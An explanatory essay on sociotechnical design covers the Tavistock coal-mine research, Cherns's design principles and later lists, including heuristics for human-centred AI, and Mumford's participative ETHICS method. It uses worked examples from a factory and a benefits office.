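# Sociotechnical design principles and how to apply them to systems of people and automation

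## Where sociotechnical design comes from

Sociotechnical design is an approach to planning work in which designers treat the choice of technology and the organisation of the people who use it as one problem. Its central claim is that the two depend on each other so closely that the best choice for one alone can harm the whole. A *sociotechnical system* is a set of people and technology that depend on each other in this way to turn inputs into outputs. Examples include a coal mine, a weaving shed, a power station, and an office where staff and software decide benefit claims.

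Sociotechnical design grew out of research in British coal mines around 1950 by the Tavistock Institute of Human Relations in London, which applied psychology and social science to practical problems. Its researchers later worked in textile mills, chemical plants and paper mills. In 1976 the social scientist Albert Cherns condensed the approach into a short list of design principles, which are easier to understand with some knowledge of what had gone wrong, and occasionally right, in the mines.

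### Longwall mining and the Haighmoor seam

Before mechanisation, miners dug coal by hand in small groups. Each group was responsible for the whole cycle of work on its own short stretch of face and largely managed itself. Cutting machines and conveyor belts then allowed mines to work one long continuous face, the "longwall". *Alternative Work Organizations*, by Trist, Higgin and colleagues, describes Durham pits where a longwall unit had two 80-yard faces, one on either side of a main tunnel, and about forty men worked it over three shifts.

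The shifts formed a daily cycle. Cuttermen undercut the coal with electrical machines, "scufflers" cleared out the cut, and a driller prepared the coal for explosives. On the next shift, fillers shovelled the broken coal onto a conveyor and propped up the roof as they went. On the third shift, pullers moved the conveyor forward and stonemen extended the tunnels. Each group had to work with the face as the previous group had left it, so a carelessly placed roof prop on one shift slowed the work on another.

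Mines nonetheless ran the longwall as a set of separate jobs. In *The evolution of socio-technical systems* (1981), Eric Trist, a founding member of the Tavistock, wrote that the larger scale of working had led to each man doing a single task. Responsibility for coordinating the tasks had passed to supervisors outside the groups, whose methods had become coercive.

In the newly nationalised coal industry, productivity lagged behind mechanisation, men were leaving for factory jobs, and absenteeism among those who stayed averaged 20 per cent. The Tavistock had public money to find and spread working practices that raised productivity without much new capital, but its researchers were not welcome underground under the auspices of the National Coal Board. They got in through Ken Bamforth, a former miner then training at the institute, who revisited his old colliery in South Yorkshire in 1949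 and reported a new way of working in the Haighmoor seam.

Better roof control had made it possible to mine the Haighmoor seam "shortwall", that is, on shorter faces. The area general manager had devised the technical scheme, and the men, with their union's support, had proposed how to staff it. They worked in groups that ran the whole cycle, swapped roles and shifts among themselves and needed very little supervision. Trist visited and remembered low absenteeism, few accidents, high productivity and obvious commitment, while conventional faces in the same pit had all the industry's usual troubles. The miners told the researchers that they had based the arrangement on the small groups used before mechanisation.

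This account is a recollection, published some thirty years later and without figures. The Coal Board's divisional management refused to let the research continue and objected to any mention of the Haighmoor in print. The field's founding paper, *Some social and psychological consequences of the Longwall Method of coal-getting* by Trist and Bamforth (1951), therefore deals with conventional longwall working. According to the summary that accompanies Talking About Organizations' *Sociotechnical Systems*, the paper is about how mechanisation broke up the social structure of the workers it was supposed to benefit.

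Trist thought the managers feared losing power at a time when they wanted tighter control to speed up mechanisation. The managers also argued that self-regulating groups might succeed on the Haighmoor's short faces but would not be feasible on the longwalls that most of the industry used.

### Organisational choice

That argument rested on technological determinism, in this setting the belief that a given technology leaves only one sensible way to organise the work. Ropohl's *Philosophy of Socio-Technical Systems* describes this belief as prevalent in industrial sociology, where scholars treated technology as the independent variable, to which the mental and social conditions of work had to adapt. Engineers worked on the same assumption. According to Trist, they designed whatever organisation the machines seemed to require, and firms expected to make up for any harm to workers afterwards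 through better terms of employment or friendlier management. The Tavistock had seen that remedy fall short at the Glacier Metal Company, an engineering firm with progressive personnel policies. Relations between management and labour changed a great deal there, but the jobs stayed the same and the shop floor remained split from the rest of the company.

The Tavistock researchers spoke instead of *organisational choice*, meaning that a technology usually permits more than one workable organisation, so somebody chooses among them, knowingly or not. They could not establish this from the Haighmoor seam, because the layout of the coalface and the organisation of work had changed there at the same time. For a fair test, they needed to compare two organisations using the same technology. They searched other coalfields and found only one, Durham, where both the Board's division and the miners'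 union were willing to take part.

Trist, Higgin and colleagues compared two longwall panels in the same seam at neighbouring pits, with the same cutting technology and set of roles. On the conventional panel, 38 men worked in 14 groups. Each group had its own pay agreement and was responsible only for its one main task. On the other panel, which the miners called "composite", 41 men formed one group and shared one pay packet equally. They rotated tasks, shifts and workmates using their own system. On average, each man there worked at 3.6 of the main tasks, compared with exactly one on the conventional panel.

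A self-regulating group of 41 was able to run a mechanised three-shift longwall, and that is enough to make the case for organisational choice. The composite panel also produced more coal, but the case does not depend on it. The choice was still limited, because the timetable for winding coal up the shaft confined filling to the first two shifts of the day, and the men at the face could not change that by agreement among themselves.

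Many people still believed in technological determinism after this result. Trist recalled that readers took other industrial research of the period to support determinism, including Joan Woodward's work relating the structure of firms to their type of technology. Such a pattern is weaker evidence than it looks, because it shows only what managers with a given technology usually do. In the mines, managers usually did the same thing because they believed nothing else would work.

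### The work system as an open system

In Durham, the researchers found that two forms of organisation were possible. They drew on biology to explain why the two coped so differently with trouble. In 1950 the biologist Ludwig von Bertalanffy published a paper on *open systems*, which survive by exchanging materials, energy or information with a changing environment. A candle flame, for example, keeps roughly the same shape while wax and air flow through it continuously. Von Bertalanffy called such a condition a steady state.

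*On closed and open systems* describes two relevant properties of open systems. An open system can regulate itself, returning to its steady state after a disturbance. It also has "equifinality", which means it can reach the same end from different starting points and by different routes, whereas a closed system's starting conditions determine where it finishes.

A coal face takes in timber, power and empty tubs and sends out coal, and on any day the roof may break, a belt may snap or the tubs may fail to arrive. A fixed plan works only if conditions at the start are the ones it assumes. When the cycle fell behind on the composite panel, the men worked faster or did the most crucial tasks first and left the rest for later. When they were ahead, they began the next task. A conventional group that finished early could not move on, because the next task belonged to somebody else. When a conventional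 group lost time, managers had to deal with the delay by paying pullers to finish the filling and sending extra men to the face.

Sociotechnical writers call a disturbance of this sort a *variance*, meaning a deviation from the expected state of the material, information or process. A variance is *key* if it strongly affects output or cost, and Trist counted social costs as well as operating ones. A *self-regulating group* is a work group that decides within limits how to do its task and corrects its own deviations. Older texts say "autonomous group", although Trist conceded that no group inside an organisation can be completely autonomous. He argued that such groups work because people who can help one another and trade tasks can control more of the key variances than they could if each dealt separately with an outside supervisor.

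Fred Emery, an Australian social scientist at the Tavistock, added equipment to this theory about people in a 1959 monograph. In the passage that Trist quotes, Emery argues that technology mediates between an enterprise's goals and the outside world, and so acts as one of the main "boundary conditions" on its social system, a kind of internal environment. Nobody can therefore work out the conditions that keep an enterprise stable by studying only its people. In Durham, for example, someone who knew everything about the miners' skills, loyalties and pay would still not know that, because of the winding timetable, coal left on the face at the end of the second shift had to wait until the next day to leave the pit.

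Emery also set out what an analyst should look at. On the technical side there were eight dimensions:

- the natural characteristics of the material
- the level of mechanisation
- the unit operations, meaning the steps that change the material's state
- how central each operation is to the whole
- the maintenance arrangements
- the supply arrangements
- the spread of the process over space and time
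- the physical setting of the work

Emery placed roles, methods of payment, the supervisory relationship and workplace culture on the social side. He thought good personal relations within the group would develop only after the structure made them possible.

This theory changes the supervisor's job. Boxer (2023), in *In which socio-technical open systems reach a limit*, quotes Emery's proposition that the supervisor's main task is to manage the boundary conditions between workers and their task. In a mine, that would mean making sure tubs and timber arrive and letting the men decide who fills and who pulls.

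Boxer objects that managers outside the group still decided what the task was, so the group regulated itself only in pursuit of ends that others had set. Boxer argues that this works only while managers can predict what customers will want. *On closed and open systems* contains a related criticism, that Emery and Trist confined "openness" to enterprises whose main goal is to control their environment. Both criticisms fairly describe the early theory, which offers much more on how a group can meet a target than on who should choose it.

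An analyst also has to decide which system to study. Trist distinguished the *primary work system* from whole organisations and from the larger systems of industries and communities. A primary work system is a bounded unit that carries out a whole task, often one or more groups with their equipment. It can be much bigger than a team. At Saab's engine plant, many assembly teams of three belonged to one primary work system, and in the mines the system for one seam could include more than a hundred people, along with their machinery, support staff and managers.

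Some organisations fall partly outside the theory. Emery used the word "sociotechnical" only for organisations that depend directly on material means for their output. He excluded those that exist mainly to maintain or change values, norms or the distribution of power. Trist saw hospitals as both kinds at once, which helps to explain why some of their dilemmas are so hard.

### Joint optimisation

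At first the Tavistock researchers described their aim as the "best match" between the social and the technical system. Emery defined this aim more precisely in the 1960s, during the Norwegian Industrial Democracy project, a series of workplace experiments planned with the national confederations of employers and unions. He called it *joint optimisation*, which means designing the social and technical parts together to get the best result for the whole rather than for either part.

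Trist argued that people and equipment should be optimised together because they work differently but depend on each other. Equipment follows the laws of the natural sciences, while people have purposes and behave in ways that the human sciences describe. A designer therefore cannot derive a good organisation from a machine's specification, or a good machine from the design of the organisation. But neither people nor equipment can turn an input into an output alone, so Trist concluded that optimising only one will leave the whole system worse off than it could be.

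That conclusion is a little too strong. It holds where the value of a technical choice depends on a social one, or the reverse, and somebody has to check this in each workplace. If the best machine setting stayed the best whatever the crew did, an engineer and a personnel manager could make their decisions separately without losing anything.

Even a simple system can have such a dependence. Suppose a factory has a carton-folding machine that can run at three speeds. The machine jams more often at higher speeds, and it stops during each jam. Currently, the crew must call a mechanic, and each stop lasts five minutes. Alternatively, the crew could learn to clear jams themselves in one minute.

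| Cartons per hour of running | Jams per hour of running | Actual hourly output, mechanic clears jams | Actual hourly output, crew clears jams |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 | 80 | 95 |
| 120 | 4 | 90 | 113 |
| 140 | 12 | 70 | 117 |

At the top speed, twelve five-minute jams add an hour of stoppage to every hour of running, so the machine makes 140 cartons in two hours, or 70 an hour. At the middle speed, stoppages add only 20 minutes, so it makes 120 cartons in 80 minutes, or 90 an hour. An engineer who looked only at running speed would pick the fastest setting and get the lowest output. A personnel manager who wanted the fewest interruptions for the crew would pick the slowest setting and also get fewer cartons than at the middle speed.

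If the crew clear their own jams, the fastest setting becomes the most productive. Training them to do so adds about 15 cartons an hour at the slowest setting and 47 at the fastest, so the decisions about how fast to run the machine and who clears the jams have to be made together. Trist counted job satisfaction, as well as economic performance, as a result of the fit between people and equipment. A crew might reasonably think that four extra cartons an hour are not worth twelve interruptions.

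In the conventional longwall in Durham, parts of the system did well at the expense of the whole. Cuttermen earned by the yard, so they did not mind leaving some coal for the fillers to dig out. Fillers earned by the ton and gave little thought to how their roof supports would affect the pullers. They also left an average of 11 per cent of the coal on the face, which the pullers had to clear before starting their own job. Trist, Higgin and colleagues found that the men spent 32 per cent of their time at the face on work outside the main cycle. Of that, 7 points had unavoidable causes and the other 25 were work that one group had made for another. Nobody objected much, because the extra work was paid. On the composite panel, where everyone shared the same pay, the extra work almost disappeared.

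The parts in this case are work groups. The two panels differed in both their pay systems and their grouping, so we cannot tell from the figures how much each contributed. But the boundaries between the 14 groups followed the technical operations almost exactly, and organising people around the machinery's sequence of tasks turned out to be a poor way to run it.

### The operator outside the process

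Coal mining in the 1950s still relied heavily on physical strength. To see where automation might lead, the Tavistock researchers also studied chemical plants and power stations, where continuous processes largely ran themselves. In Trist's summary, the worker there was now outside the technology, adjusting, interpreting and monitoring it. The job required perception and an understanding of the process instead of the strength and manual skill it had once required. Operators also usually depended on one another, because their essential task was to keep a complex system in a steady state. Trist described each of these workers as the manager of a work system.

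On this evidence, automated equipment had taken over the routine transformation of materials, but people still had to deal with the variances, so the system still had a social part. The researchers thought such industries might come to need self-regulating groups for practical reasons, regardless of how managers felt about sharing power. Woodward had already noticed that continuous-process plants employed fewer supervisors than mass-production plants.

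The need for change was not enough to bring it about. When the steel company Richard Thomas and Baldwin prepared to build what was to be the most modern steelworks in Europe, its director of education and training asked the Tavistock to help devise an organisation to suit the new equipment. The plan was to work it out in workshops with managers, foremen, operators and shop stewards. But the ground was marshier than expected, construction fell behind, costs rose, and the workshops never took place. The company hurriedly put together an organisation that brought back all the old roles and practices, with consequences that Trist called severe.

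## Cherns's principles and their later versions

A designer cannot copy the organisation of a coal face into a paper mill or a benefits office, so applying the Tavistock's findings elsewhere required more general rules. Cherns published a list of nine principles in 1976. STS Roundtable's *Our Evolving Heritage of STSD* recounts that he distilled them from the writings of Trist, Emery and other Tavistock researchers. He published a revised list of ten in 1987.

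### The two lists

Later writers disagree about the order, names and number of the principles. Ang, Sankaran and Liu, in *Advancing sociotechnical systems theory*, say that both papers list nine, but only the first does. In the table below, the 1976 column follows the list in Enid Mumford's *Socio-technical Design*, and the 1987 column follows Morita's *The Development of the Principle of Socio-technical Design and its Current Significance* (2007).

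| 1976 | 1987 | What designers should do | A question to ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Compatibility | 1. Compatibility | Use a design process that fits the aims of the design | If staff are to make decisions in the new system, are they making any now? |
| 2. Minimal critical specification | 2. Minimal critical specification | Fix what is essential and nothing more | Which of these rules could we leave out? |
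| 3. Sociotechnical criterion | 3. Variance control | Eliminate variances, or control them as near as possible to where they arise | Who notices a problem first, and can that person correct it? |
| 4. Multifunctionality | 7. Multifunctional principle | Give groups more skills than their daily work needs | Who could take over if the work changed? |
| 5. Boundary location | 4. Boundary location | Divide groups at natural breaks in the work, without blocking shared knowledge | What do people on each side need to learn from the other? |
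| 6. Information flow | 5. Information flow | Send information first to the people who will act on it | Who sees the figures first, the group or its manager? |
| (none) | 6. Power and authority | Give people authority over the resources their work requires | Can people obtain what they need to meet their responsibilities? |
| 7. Support congruence | 8. Support congruence | Make rewards and management behaviour reinforce the behaviour the design depends on | Does the pay system reward cooperation or discourage it? |
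| 8. Design and human values | (no separate entry) | Create jobs with reasonable demands, learning, decisions and support | Would a capable person want to stay in this job? |
| (none) | 9. Transitional organisation | Plan how the organisation will work during the change | Who keeps the old system running while others build the new one? |
| 9. Incompletion | 10. Incompletion, or the Forth Bridge principle | Treat the design as permanently unfinished | Who will revise the system, and when? |

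The Forth Bridge is a railway bridge in Scotland. According to a popular saying, its painters finish at one end and then start again at the other.

It is safer to cite these principles by name than by number, because "principle 4" is multifunctionality in the earlier list and boundary location in the later one. "Variance control" is just a clearer name for the old sociotechnical criterion. The later list drops "design and human values", under which Mumford gives six features of a good job. Other principles still cover most of these features. For example, multifunctionality provides for learning, minimal critical specification for an area of decision-making, and support congruence for social support. But no remaining principle would lead a designer to ask whether a job "leads to a desirable future", the sixth feature.

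The two additions cover conditions that the first list did not address. Cherns added power and authority because a group cannot correct its own variances if somebody else controls the tools and materials. He added transitional organisation because somebody has to move the workplace from the old system to the new one. In Ang and colleagues' account of this principle, the design team drives the transition while the operating teams learn to run the system, redesign it and work together.

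That last skill is why the principles for a design and the principles for its design team belong together. If a design is never finished, the people who operate the system will eventually have to redesign it, and they can learn how by taking part in the original design. If experts settle everything in private, they may produce an excellent plan for a self-regulating group, but its members will have had no practice in regulating their own work. Cherns made a related point in 1976 with his compatibility principle, which held that nobody could build a participative organisation without letting people help design their own jobs.

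### Longer lists and wider uses

According to Morita, designers in this early period worked almost entirely at the level of the work group and found it hard to deal with offices or whole organisations. Frank Heller of the Tavistock reworked the principles in 1989, when microelectronics was spreading quickly through factories. He grouped nine principles under two headings, one about flexibility and balance and the other about human needs. He added motivation and extended the idea of support to cover the trust that users outside the organisation have in a technology. Heller also criticised the habit of putting technology first, citing the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station.

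Dutch researchers and consultants went further and redesigned whole organisations to suit a business strategy. Their list of eleven principles, which Morita takes from a book published in 2000, begins with how to group the basic work processes and place the equipment. It also makes the self-managing team the smallest unit of organisation. Cherns never listed self-regulation as a principle, although much of his list makes little sense without it.

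In the same year Chris Clegg, a British organisational psychologist, published nineteen principles meant for workplaces full of information technology. He divided them into content principles, about what a system should be like, process principles, about how to carry out the design, and seven "meta-principles" about the designer's general outlook. McKay, Davis and colleagues (2020), in *Designing Socio-Technical Systems*, list the meta-principles, which in slightly plainer words are:

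- design is systemic, so a change to one part affects others
- values and mindsets are central to it
- it involves choices
- it should meet the needs of the business, the users and their managers
- it is a long social process
- social influences shape it
- it is contingent, so there is no single best solution

Clegg's other twelve principles include integrating core processes, keeping systems simple enough for users to understand, and providing resources for design work. He also described design practice as a sociotechnical system, which makes the connection between the design and the design team explicit.

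Clegg's most important addition for automated work was to treat the allocation of tasks between people and machines as a design choice too, whereas Cherns's multifunctionality was about people's skills. McKay and colleagues explain that this principle is needed because designers often make the choice early and without noticing, based on their own assumptions. By the time anyone consults the users, the software already does certain tasks and the staff do whatever remains. McKay and colleagues point out that such early decisions also violate minimal critical specification, because they settle how people will work before those people have had a say.

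Cherns and Clegg drew on experience and earlier writing. In 2022, Herrmann, Jahnke and Nolte tried a more systematic method, which Herrmann (2024) describes in *Comparing Socio-technical Design Principles with Guidelines for Human-centered AI*. They started with 17 papers on sociotechnical design and five neighbouring subjects: job design, privacy, the planning of work processes, how people interact with computers, and how computers help people to work together. They extracted 173 items from these papers and grouped them into 13 categories. They then tried to assign 306 problems to the categories. The problems had been recorded in 13 cases, in settings such as health care, manufacturing and education. Problems that fitted nowhere, or categories that overlapped, were signs that the scheme needed changing. This process produced eight heuristics, or rules of thumb.

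This procedure gives some evidence that the heuristics cover the problems people have. Visibility, meaning that people can see how the work is going, received the largest share of the assignments, more than a fifth. The procedure cannot show that following the heuristics would have prevented the problems, and a frequent problem is not necessarily serious.

Only one of the 13 cases involved AI, so Herrmann revised the heuristics two years later. He searched Google Scholar, found 795 different publications, and kept 13 useful reviews of guidelines for human-centred AI. He found five more in their reference lists. He extracted 44 aspects from the 18 papers, grouped them under eight headings such as transparency, autonomy and fairness, and added them to the existing text.

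| Heuristic, in short | Examples of what Herrmann added for AI |
|---|---|
| Visibility of the work and feedback on it | People can explore how the AI behaves and see which of their colleagues' contributions came from it |
| Flexibility in doing tasks, so that the system can evolve | Teams decide when to use AI and can change or veto its output |
| Communication for work and for social relations | People always know whether they are dealing with a person or a chatbot |
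| Information exchange that eases mental work | The AI supplies documents that support its output |
| Balance of effort and benefit | The strain of overseeing AI counts as part of the effort |
| Compatibility of outside demands, skills and system features | The organisation, as well as the software, helps people to meet demands such as fairness |
| Efficient allocation of tasks towards whole goals | Comparisons of cost include training, retraining and controlling the AI |
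| Supportive technology for productive work without errors | Users can interrupt an automated process temporarily and take over |

The additions are sensible, but they come from guidelines and Herrmann did not test them against a new collection of AI problems, so less evidence supports them than supports the original eight. His most useful general point is that an organisation can make up for some weaknesses of AI. For instance, if users cannot understand an output and the software cannot explain it, a data analyst or subject expert can.

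Herrmann also found that sociotechnical methods have mostly served people who work inside the system and done too little about fairness towards those outside it, such as a person whose claim an office rejects. He suggested a further heuristic, "value implantation", to make fairness part of the values and responsibilities of the people inside. Adding it would return human values to the list in a different role, since Cherns's entry was about the quality of the workers' own jobs.

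The lists have continued to grow. Imanghaliyeva, Thompson and colleagues (2020), in *A Synthesis of Sociotechnical Principles for System Design*, merged seventy years of lists into one. Ang and colleagues adapted 26 existing principles for teams of people and intelligent robots, and added eight more. They argued that earlier writers had assumed fairly stable technology, whereas people and robots in these teams both learn and change. They developed their list through structured discussion in a small expert team that had watched such projects for three years, and they say it needs extensive practical testing. With 34 entries, it is also hard to use. "Adaptability", "continuous", "incompletion" and "transitional" are separate principles, though all four mean that a designer should expect change.

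Some of Cherns's terms have changed meaning in later work. Cherns uses "compatibility" for a match between the design process and its aims, while Herrmann uses it for a match between demands, skills and technology. For Cherns, a variance is a deviation that somebody should correct, but in Herrmann's survey of AI guidelines "variance" means offering users several different outputs, which is considered desirable. Such confusion causes practical problems. *Leveraging socio-technical systems to tackle grand challenges* (Davis, Hughes and colleagues, 2025) describes an Australian project to build a robot that drives long screws into timber. The project's engineers and social scientists first had to agree on what they meant by "autonomy", "variance control" and "joint optimisation".

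### What kind of claim a principle makes

The reasons for following these principles differ. Some work best as checklist items, which remind a designer to look at something and leave open what the designer will find. Herrmann prefers the word "heuristics" because information technology changes so fast that any principle can be only tentatively valid. Several of Clegg's meta-principles are also reminders, such as the statement that social influences shape design, which nobody can obey or break. But a team can complete every step of a checklist and still miss how one part of the system affects another. McKay and colleagues describe this weakness as the difference between being systematic and being systemic.

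Other principles are hypotheses about what works. Variance control implies that a group able to correct its own deviations will lose less time than one that has to wait for a supervisor, and a researcher can test this by comparing two such groups. Compatibility is also a hypothesis. It implies that a participative workplace will fail if it is designed without participation, but it gives no reason to want a participative workplace.

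That reason has to come from a value. Mumford writes that practitioners of sociotechnical design always had two main objectives, to humanise work and to make it more democratic. But Cherns argued for moving control, information and discretion to the people doing the work on grounds of efficiency and reliability, not moral grounds, according to an online summary of his *The Principles of Sociotechnical Design* (1976).

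The same principle can have both kinds of support, and which one a designer relies on matters when results disappoint. Suppose a trial finds that self-regulating groups produce no more than supervised ones. A manager who adopted them to raise output now has a reason to drop them, but someone who thinks adults should have a say in their own work does not. The University of St Andrews' *Socio-technical Systems* lists the conflict between humanistic and managerial values among the field's problems, along with the lack of agreed criteria for success. Designers can avoid some of this conflict by stating at the start which principles they would give up if results were poor.

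Clegg called his principles "necessary but not sufficient" for a substantial contribution to design practice, and thought they needed supporting methods and tools. Even if a designer knows that information should go first to the people who will act on it, somebody still has to trace the work in a particular office to identify those people.

The claim that the principles are necessary is harder to defend. The miners of the Haighmoor seam had a working system more than 25 years before Cherns published anything on the subject, so good design does not depend on having a list. Clegg might reply that successful designs follow the principles even if the designers have never heard of them. But that is a factual claim about each of the nineteen principles, and one good system that ignored a principle would disprove the claim for that principle. Clegg's own view that design is contingent gives us reason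 to expect such exceptions. It is easier to accept the weaker claim that a designer who sets a principle aside should be able to explain why it does not apply.

### When two principles conflict

Sometimes a designer has to set one principle aside because it conflicts with another. Suppose a benefits office has a team of caseworkers for each district, and all the teams use software that checks applications and recommends decisions. Many claims for help with rent arrive without proof of the amount. One team starts phoning landlords and accepts their word, while another waits for a signed letter.

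Minimal critical specification and variance control both support leaving the teams alone. Each team has dealt with a problem where it arose, and the team that telephones now pays people sooner. But two tenants with the same rent and the same missing document get different treatment because they live in different districts, and the staff who handle appeals have to defend two standards. Clegg's principle that the parts of a system should be congruent supports one rule for everybody.

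Mumford resolves part of this conflict by stressing that minimal critical specification also requires designers to specify whatever is essential. The standard of proof is a strong candidate because it determines who gets money, but who makes the telephone call, and when, is not. The office can therefore set one standard of proof and let each team decide how to meet it, provided that any team can propose changing the standard for all.

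The rest of the conflict is real. A standard that suits a district of large commercial landlords may exclude tenants elsewhere who rent a room informally. Someone has to weigh equal rules against an equal chance of satisfying them, and no list of principles ranks the two. Discretion also makes coordination harder. Mumford reports a lesson from Volvo's Kalmar plant, where a single group assembled an entire car. Self-managing groups separated by space and time found it harder to coordinate than groups under a bureaucracy did, and they needed excellent information systems and production targets that management could accept. An office that wants its teams to keep their discretion should expect to need something similar, such as regularly comparing how teams decide similar claims.

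Herrmann found a different conflict in the AI guidelines. Some call for accurate and reliable output, while others recommend giving users several outputs to choose from. He traces this to a tension between the belief that people can design and supervise AI to always give appropriate results and the recognition that it may be wrong. In the benefits office, the software could recommend one decision for each claim, or set out two possible readings of a doubtful claim with the evidence for each. A single recommendation is quicker to use and easier to test. Two readings may lead caseworkers to different decisions on the same claim, but they leave the caseworker with a real choice, which is valuable when the software is wrong.

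The designer can have the software give a single answer to some questions and more than one to others. A single answer suits the question of whether an income falls below a limit, because this is arithmetic and a second answer would only invite mistakes. But deciding whether two people sharing a flat count as a couple takes judgement, and a single confident answer would hide that. To decide well which questions should get a single answer, the office needs to measure how often the software is right about each kind, which it cannot learn from any principle.

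Research on how design features depend on one another may help with other conflicts. *What To Do When You Can't Have It All* proposes a theory of such dependencies, which significantly distinguished higher-performing manufacturers from lower-performing ones. More than 50 industrial sites in the United States have used software based on it. This correlation does not prove that a factory, let alone an office, would improve by rearranging its features. But it suggests asking which features are useless without each other, which is often easier to answer than which principle matters more. For example, if caseworkers have no time to telephone landlords, permission to do so is useless, and the office can give it up without losing anything.

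Where a real choice remains, the designer should at least leave a record of it. McKay and colleagues ask who made the decision, on what basis, and whether anyone could later audit and undo it. The record matters because a conflict between principles is often also a conflict between people. When Davis and colleagues helped British organisations plan for hybrid working after the pandemic, they had to deal with conflicting visions of work among people at different levels. In the benefits office, caseworkers might readily give up uniform rules, managers might readily give up local discretion, and claimants might care mainly about being paid on time.

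## Setting up the project: who takes part and where the boundary runs

Before a project team can analyse work, somebody has to decide who is on the team and what counts as the system. Organisations often make both decisions by default when they hand the project to the computer department.

### The argument for compatibility

Under Cherns's compatibility principle, people who will make decisions in a new system should help design it. According to STS Roundtable's *Renewal of the Conceptual Foundation for STS Design (STSD)*, the Dutch researcher Hans van Beinum went further, arguing that a design can be effective only if the design process already has the participation, self-regulation and local autonomy that people want in the finished organisation.

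The argument is roughly that a system that leaves decisions to its staff depends on their judgement, which draws on knowledge of the work that outside designers lack. Designers who did without that knowledge would produce a system that fits the work badly, and the staff would feel little commitment to making it succeed.

The argument for including workers in design is stronger when much of what they know is local and unwritten. Caseworkers in a benefits office, for example, know which landlords answer the telephone and which question on the form people misread. A system's dependence on its users' judgement is not enough by itself to justify including them. A car depends on its driver's judgement, but manufacturers can learn what they need by testing prototypes on a few drivers, because driving is much the same everywhere.

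*A Lifetime of Theory and Action on the Ethical Use of Computers* (Porra and Hirschheim, 2007) describes a case that supports the claim about knowledge. Enid Mumford, a British social scientist who applied sociotechnical ideas to office computing, surveyed job satisfaction among sales clerks at a firm called Turners Asbestos Cement. She discussed the results with the clerks, suggested that they think about solutions, and then forgot about it. The technical designers used her survey to plan a new organisation for the office and presented it to the clerks. The clerks said nothing until a senior clerk politely explained that they had been designing one too. Their plan solved most of the office's problems, and the firm adopted it. Nobody ran the two plans side by side, but the designers had good survey data and preferred the clerks' plan once they saw it.

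The claim about commitment has weaker support. In the 1980s the American computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation built XSEL, a program to help salespeople list the right parts for each customer's order. Salespeople belonged to the design group and tested prototypes for about three years. This participation persuaded people to try the finished program, and the sales offices welcomed it, but Porra and Hirschheim report that they gradually stopped using it. It added a step to each sale, and a salesperson could make a rough list from memory faster than XSEL could work through its 15,000 rules.

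There is also a moral argument for participation. In *A Participative Approach to Forward Planning and System Change*, Hawgood, Land and Mumford hold that people have a right to influence how their own work is organised. On this view, a manager who could design an equally good system alone would still have a duty to involve the staff.

### Consulting users and giving them a say

At Turners, the designers had consulted the clerks by reading the survey, but the clerks gained a say in the decision only when the firm was willing to drop the designers' plan. A useful test for any project is whether the users' disagreement could change the outcome.

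Hawgood and colleagues distinguish three forms of participation. In the *consultative* form, senior managers decide after asking the groups concerned for their views, which suits long-term strategy. In the *representative* form, staff from the affected departments sit in the design group. In the *consensus* form, a design group of five or six staff, with a technical expert and a trainer, works out the details for one department and takes its ideas back to all the staff for discussion and agreement. Hawgood and colleagues doubt that the consensus form is feasible in a department of more than fifty people.

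A benefits office with 200 caseworkers could therefore have representatives choose its software and let each district team settle its own working arrangements by consensus. Mumford (1996), *Designing for Freedom in a Technical World*, describes how Digital extended the representative form to involve more of its large sales force. The design group sent an account of every meeting to each American sales office and asked the staff for their views by e-mail when a decision was difficult.

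Mumford's rule gave direct users the main part in design and had the design group consult indirect users on matters that affect them. Claimants never operate the office's software, so under this rule they would be consulted at most, although they have more to lose than anyone else. An office could reasonably depart from the rule by giving a tenants' advice service a seat in the group when standards of proof are discussed.

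### The ETHICS method

Mumford turned these ideas into a method called ETHICS, short for Effective Technical and Human Implementation of Computer-based Systems. A steering group of managers and union representatives sets the objectives and limits. A design group, made up mainly of future users, does the detailed work, and its technical members teach the others the skills they need. Leitch and Warren (2010), in *ETHICS*, list fifteen stages in the 1986 version, some of which are combined here:

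1. Decide whether the organisation needs to change at all.
2. Set the boundaries of the system.
3. Describe how the existing system works.
4. Define the key objectives, the key tasks and the information they require.
5. Diagnose weak links in efficiency, for which Mumford used variance analysis.
6. Find out by questionnaire how well the present jobs satisfy the people who do them.
7. Forecast the changes that the new system will have to cope with.
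8. Rank the objectives that come out of these diagnoses.
9. Design the organisation and, in parallel, choose the technology.
10. Plan the work in detail, including responsibilities and flows of data.
11. Introduce the system, then evaluate it against the objectives.

Joint optimisation begins at step 9, because neither the organisation nor the technology is fixed when the group starts work on the other. The forecast in step 7 has to cover a longer period than people expect. Hawgood and colleagues give the example of a system that takes three years to build, runs for five, and stays in use for two more while its replacement is being built. Its designers have to foresee what the organisation will need ten years after they start.

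For ranking objectives and comparing plans, Hawgood and colleagues propose a scoring procedure. Each interest group divides 100 per cent among its goals. The design group then scores every plan on each goal, from −10 (much worse than the existing system) to +10 (much better). Multiplying weights by scores and adding the results gives each plan's value to each interest group. In the benefits office, the figures might look like this:

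| Goal | Caseworkers' weight | Managers' weight | Plan A: software decides routine claims | Plan B: software assembles the file, caseworkers decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast payment | 20% | 50% | +8 | +3 |
| Correct decisions | 40% | 40% | +2 | +4 |
| Job satisfaction | 40% | 10% | −6 | +4 |
| **Value to caseworkers** | | | **0** | **3.8** |
| **Value to managers** | | | **4.2** | **3.5** |

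The two groups disagree, but the managers' preference for Plan A depends on its making decisions more accurate than they are now. If it didn't, its accuracy score would fall to 0 and its value to managers to 3.4, so they too would prefer Plan B. The group should therefore test the software's accuracy before arguing any further.

### Objections to participation

Participation takes a lot of staff time, so Mumford devised a shorter version of her method, QUICKethics, with one questionnaire instead of two and only two days of group discussion. She used it at SKIL, a Dutch maker of power tools, where nine managers agreed on a core information system. It saved time, but only managers took part, and a shortened process can easily narrow the range of participants. Mumford also argued that firms seldom count the cost of losing staff who dislike a new system. Without such figures, nobody can say in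 general whether participation pays for itself.

Users can take part in a project without designing its software, which answers critics' further objection that unskilled users cannot design technical systems. In a demoralised department at Rolls-Royce that processed suppliers' invoices, a systems analyst designed the software while the clerks' representatives worked out three ways of organising the office. The staff chose teams that each handled all the work for a group of suppliers. Some clerks found this too demanding and asked to keep routine work, so the firm set up a service centre for them. Sociotechnical designers would not usually recommend such a centre, so its creation suggests that the clerks had real influence.

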